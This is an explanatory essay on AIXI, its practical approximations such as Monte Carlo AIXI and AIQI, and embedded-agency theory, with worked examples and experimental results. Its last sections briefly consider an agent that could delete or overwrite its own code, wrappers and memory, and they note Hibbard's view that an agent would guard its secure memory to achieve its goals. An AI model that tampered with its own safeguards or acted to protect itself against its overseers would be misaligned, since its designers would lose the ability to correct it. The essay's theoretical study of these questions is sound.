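The left side adds up the expected squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities. If the shortest description of the environment takes 1,000 bits, this total never exceeds about 693, however long the interaction lasts. Over a million steps, the average is below 0.0007 per step. The limit holds for every sequence of actions because the mixture doesn't have to predict them. Joint AIXI, which also predicts its own actions, can lose this guarantee even in an environment that only copies the agent's last action.

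Good predictions don't ensure good choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but notes that with a badly chosen prior it may never come to act optimally. For example, the prior might give most of its weight to a world where reward stops permanently if the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent would then follow that policy and never discover that departing from it doesn't end the reward.

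### A version of AIXI that runs on a workstation

AIXI's formula requires two impossible calculations, one for learning and one for planning. Veness and colleagues replaced each with a calculation a computer can do and presented the result as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a set of small decision trees that predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. One tree might use only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two bits if it is 0. There are 5 such trees that look back at most two bits, and 458,330 that look back at most five. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all of them without listing them, and the computation for each new bit grows only in proportion to the maximum number of bits the trees look back. Simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in the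 universal prior. The trees use the agent's actions as input but don't predict them, so the program keeps the loop's division between agent and environment.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all. In a grid where the agent has four actions and receives one of two percepts, looking 12 steps ahead gives $8^{12}$ possible futures, or about 69 billion. While learning, the agent simulated 500 futures per move. It simulates promising actions more often than others and picks the action with the highest average reward. During each simulation, it updates its predictions as if the imagined percepts were real, then reverses those updates before the next simulation.

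The researchers tested the agent on nine problems without telling it the rules. The table shows what it needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on eight of them.

| Problem | Main difficulty | Steps of experience | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Every position looks the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | Some positions look the same | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | Listening for the tiger behind one of two doors is only 85% reliable | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
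| Extended tiger | The agent must sit to listen and stand to open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | The agent must infer its position from its past moves | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | There are many positions, and illegal moves lose points | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent always repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker, a three-card game | The opponent hides its card and plays an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

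The agent did at least as well as two earlier general learning programs on every problem where Veness and colleagues compared them. But these problems mostly test learning, not planning. When the researchers replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, the agent's average reward hardly changed on most of them. The main exception was the extended tiger problem, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 because the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order.

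The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could see only the walls around it and any food or ghosts in a direct line, and could smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts when a power pill had made them vulnerable.

The trees limit what the agent can learn. In the Pac-Man experiment, they used at most the last 96 bits of history, which is fewer than four steps at 26 bits per step. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, and Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They also had to make the agent try random actions, because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to recognise when exploring would be worthwhile.

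An ideal version of such an agent provably comes arbitrarily close to the best average reward if its lifetime is long enough. The proof requires an environment that follows fixed rules, depends only on a limited number of recent steps, and lets the agent recover from any mistake. The last condition rules out death and permanent damage to the agent's code, which are among the main reasons for using an embedded model.

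### Learning what actions are worth without modelling the world

Researchers still use AIXI as a standard and a starting point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence, while acknowledging that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. Lewandowski and colleagues, who argue for an embedded view of agents, call practical approximations in AIXI's framework a key area of interest. Orseau himself told Muehlhauser that approximating AIXI was a very plausible way towards general AI.

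AIXI learns a model of its environment and uses that model to plan. Many practical learning programs instead learn directly which actions lead to high rewards, without a model. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI, the first agent of this kind proved to eventually act almost optimally in general environments. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random.

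If the agent totals rewards over 12 steps, it has to wait 12 steps to find out how good an action was. AIQI can handle this delay by using 12 predictors in turn. The first is used at steps 1, 13, 25 and so on. By step 13, the rewards from steps 1 to 12 are known, so that predictor can learn from them.

AIQI's future rewards depend on its own future actions, so its predictions must account for its own behaviour. The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the correct predictions for an agent that behaves like AIQI. A reflective oracle can provide such a set of hypotheses. Self-reference can therefore be a problem inside the ordinary interaction loop, even when nothing can change the agent's code.

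Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with the Monte Carlo version of AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI earned more reward in the same computing time on all three, because it doesn't have to simulate the future before each move. They gave the AIXI version fewer simulations than in the original experiments, and say it can play optimally with far more computation. So the result shows that AIQI is faster on these small problems, but it doesn't show that AIQI would eventually play better.

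AIQI can also draw the wrong conclusion from someone else's actions. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 if the player presses left every time, 0 if the player starts with left but later presses something else, and 0.3 if the player starts with any other button. AIQI watches a clumsy player who completes the sequence only 15% of the time after starting with left. It learns to expect a reward of 0.15 from starting with left, so it starts with another button. AIXI could use the same record to learn the rules and then press left every time.

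The same work also fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee prove that the agent becomes nearly optimal if it occasionally acts at random. Their proof does not need the original proof's assumption about how the agent expects to behave after unusual actions. In the earlier island example, random actions would sometimes put the agent in the water, so it could learn how it behaves there.

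Random actions are a poor solution if one of them can destroy the agent. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal action, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The theorem would still be true, because even an agent that kills itself can meet this kind of standard.

### Does the embedded definition assume too little?

Orseau and Ring offer no comparable algorithm. Their definition ranks initial programs using $\rho$, the probabilities of what the environment will do, but Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that it gives no way to calculate $\rho$. The definition also makes no assumption about what the agent observes, so it has no rule for estimating $\rho$ from observations. Hibbard considers the framework elegant and counts its ability to express any kind of embedding as a strength, but he concludes that it can't be the basis of a solution. He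 instead proposes an agent that estimates its model from its history.

The objection is strong, although Orseau and Ring suggest a starting point for $\rho$, a universal prior adjusted for what we know about the world. The adjustment is difficult because a universal prior over the contents of a memory block contains no specific information about processors, engineers or power cuts, so the designers would have to supply it. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$". They mention as one known fact that our universe allows intelligent agents to last a long time, partly because they have skulls to protect them.

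Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a definition with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. If the utility function rewards a block of bits for staying the same, and the environment leaves inactive blocks alone, then a block that does nothing, like a stone, is optimal. Other utility functions and environments would make other blocks optimal, so we can infer little from the definition alone about how an intelligent agent behaves. AIXI also depends heavily on its prior, but its formula at least specifies how it learns from percepts and how it plans.

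Orseau replied, in an interview with Muehlhauser, that he and Ring wanted a framework closer to the real world, not one that made theorems easy to prove or algorithms easy to write. If it is difficult to work with, he said, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He also thought the framework was a useful reminder that the world differs from textbook simplifications.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the framework is difficult, but not a full answer to the complaint that it assumes too little. The real world has a lot of structure that could make the problem easier. For example, skulls protect brains, and computers keep one program from writing to another's memory. A more useful embedded theory would include some of these facts, though a designer who can rely on such protection may not need an embedded theory at all.

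### A test for choosing between the models

The four assumptions behind the loop suggest four questions to ask about a particular agent:

1. Can anything change the policy while the agent is running?
2. Can anything change its record of the past?
3. Does its computation use up time, energy or other resources that affect its task?
4. Can the agent and its environment affect each other except through the listed actions and percepts?

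If the answer to all four questions is no, the loop is the better model because it is easier to work with. Even if some answers are yes, we can sometimes keep the loop by adding an action, a percept or a time limit, as long as the part of the agent that makes the choices stays protected.

| Agent | Which assumptions fail? | Is an extended loop enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program in a sealed process | Free computation, if there is a clock | Yes |
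| Robot whose processor can overheat | Free computation and closed channels; at high temperatures, possibly a fixed policy and perfect memory | Yes, until heat causes errors in its choices or memory |
| Software agent that can write to its own machine | Potentially all four | Only if it can't reach some essential part of itself |

The operating system stops other programs from changing a chess program's memory. The chess program receives the opponent's moves and sends back its own. The clock still runs while it computes, and bounded optimality accounts for this by comparing programs on how well they play within the time limit.

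The protection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a hardware fault has a one in a million chance of ruining any game, whatever the program plays. The fault lowers the expected result of every move by the same proportion, so the best move stays the same. A threat to the agent's code affects the choice of move only if some moves make the threat more likely than others. Orseau's conditions for safely using the loop, which include an unbreakable brain, are therefore stricter than necessary for this program.

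Suppose a robot can plan each movement quickly or thoroughly. Quick planning earns a reward of 0.6 and lets the processor cool. Thorough planning earns 1 but leaves the processor hot. If the robot plans thoroughly while the processor is hot, the processor shuts down and cools for that step, and the robot earns nothing.

Always planning thoroughly earns an average of 0.5 per step, and always planning quickly earns 0.6. Alternating between the two earns 0.8. If the robot's movements are its only actions, the loop can't represent this strategy, because the robot doesn't choose how long to plan. We can extend the loop by making planning time an action and adding the processor's temperature to the percepts. The robot can then learn to alternate. Deciding how long to plan must take little computation, or it would heat the processor too.

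This works as long as heat only slows or stops the processor. If heat makes the processor send the wrong command to a motor, a robot that recalculates its past choices may still learn to adapt, as in the earlier magnet example. It won't if heat damages its memory or changes how it plans. A cut-off that switches the processor off before heat causes errors would keep the extended loop accurate.

Suppose a software agent manages the files on the computer it runs on, including its own program and the record of its past actions. It can overwrite either, and other programs may be able to as well. Its calculations compete with other programs for memory and processor time, and anyone who can read its files may be able to predict what it will do.

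If an agent's task is to free up disk space, its own code is one of the large files it could delete. We can make deleting files an ordinary action in the loop, and the agent could in principle learn that deleting its code leads to no further rewards. But it might learn this only by deleting its code. The wrapper described earlier could restore the agent from a backup after it deleted or changed its code, but only if nothing, including the agent, can damage the wrapper.

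The agent's memory needs similar protection. Hibbard suggests in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent could keep a small amount of secure memory, which nothing in the environment can read or change, and use it to check a much larger memory that isn't secure. The secure memory would hold a secret key, which the agent would use to calculate a short code from each record it saved. Someone who changed a record without knowing the key would have almost no chance of producing the matching code. With a 64-bit code, a single guess would have about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right.

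The code reveals tampering but can't restore what was lost. It also wouldn't detect an attacker who replaced the whole record with an earlier version and its original code. Detecting this would require the secure memory to also store the latest step number. Hibbard adds that the agent would protect the secure memory as part of achieving its goals.

These protections fail if the agent can also write to the secure memory, the wrapper and the backup. Its designers could then use an embedded model, for which Orseau and Ring give a definition but no algorithm. Or they could move the essential parts to hardware the agent can't write to, so that the loop describes the agent accurately again.
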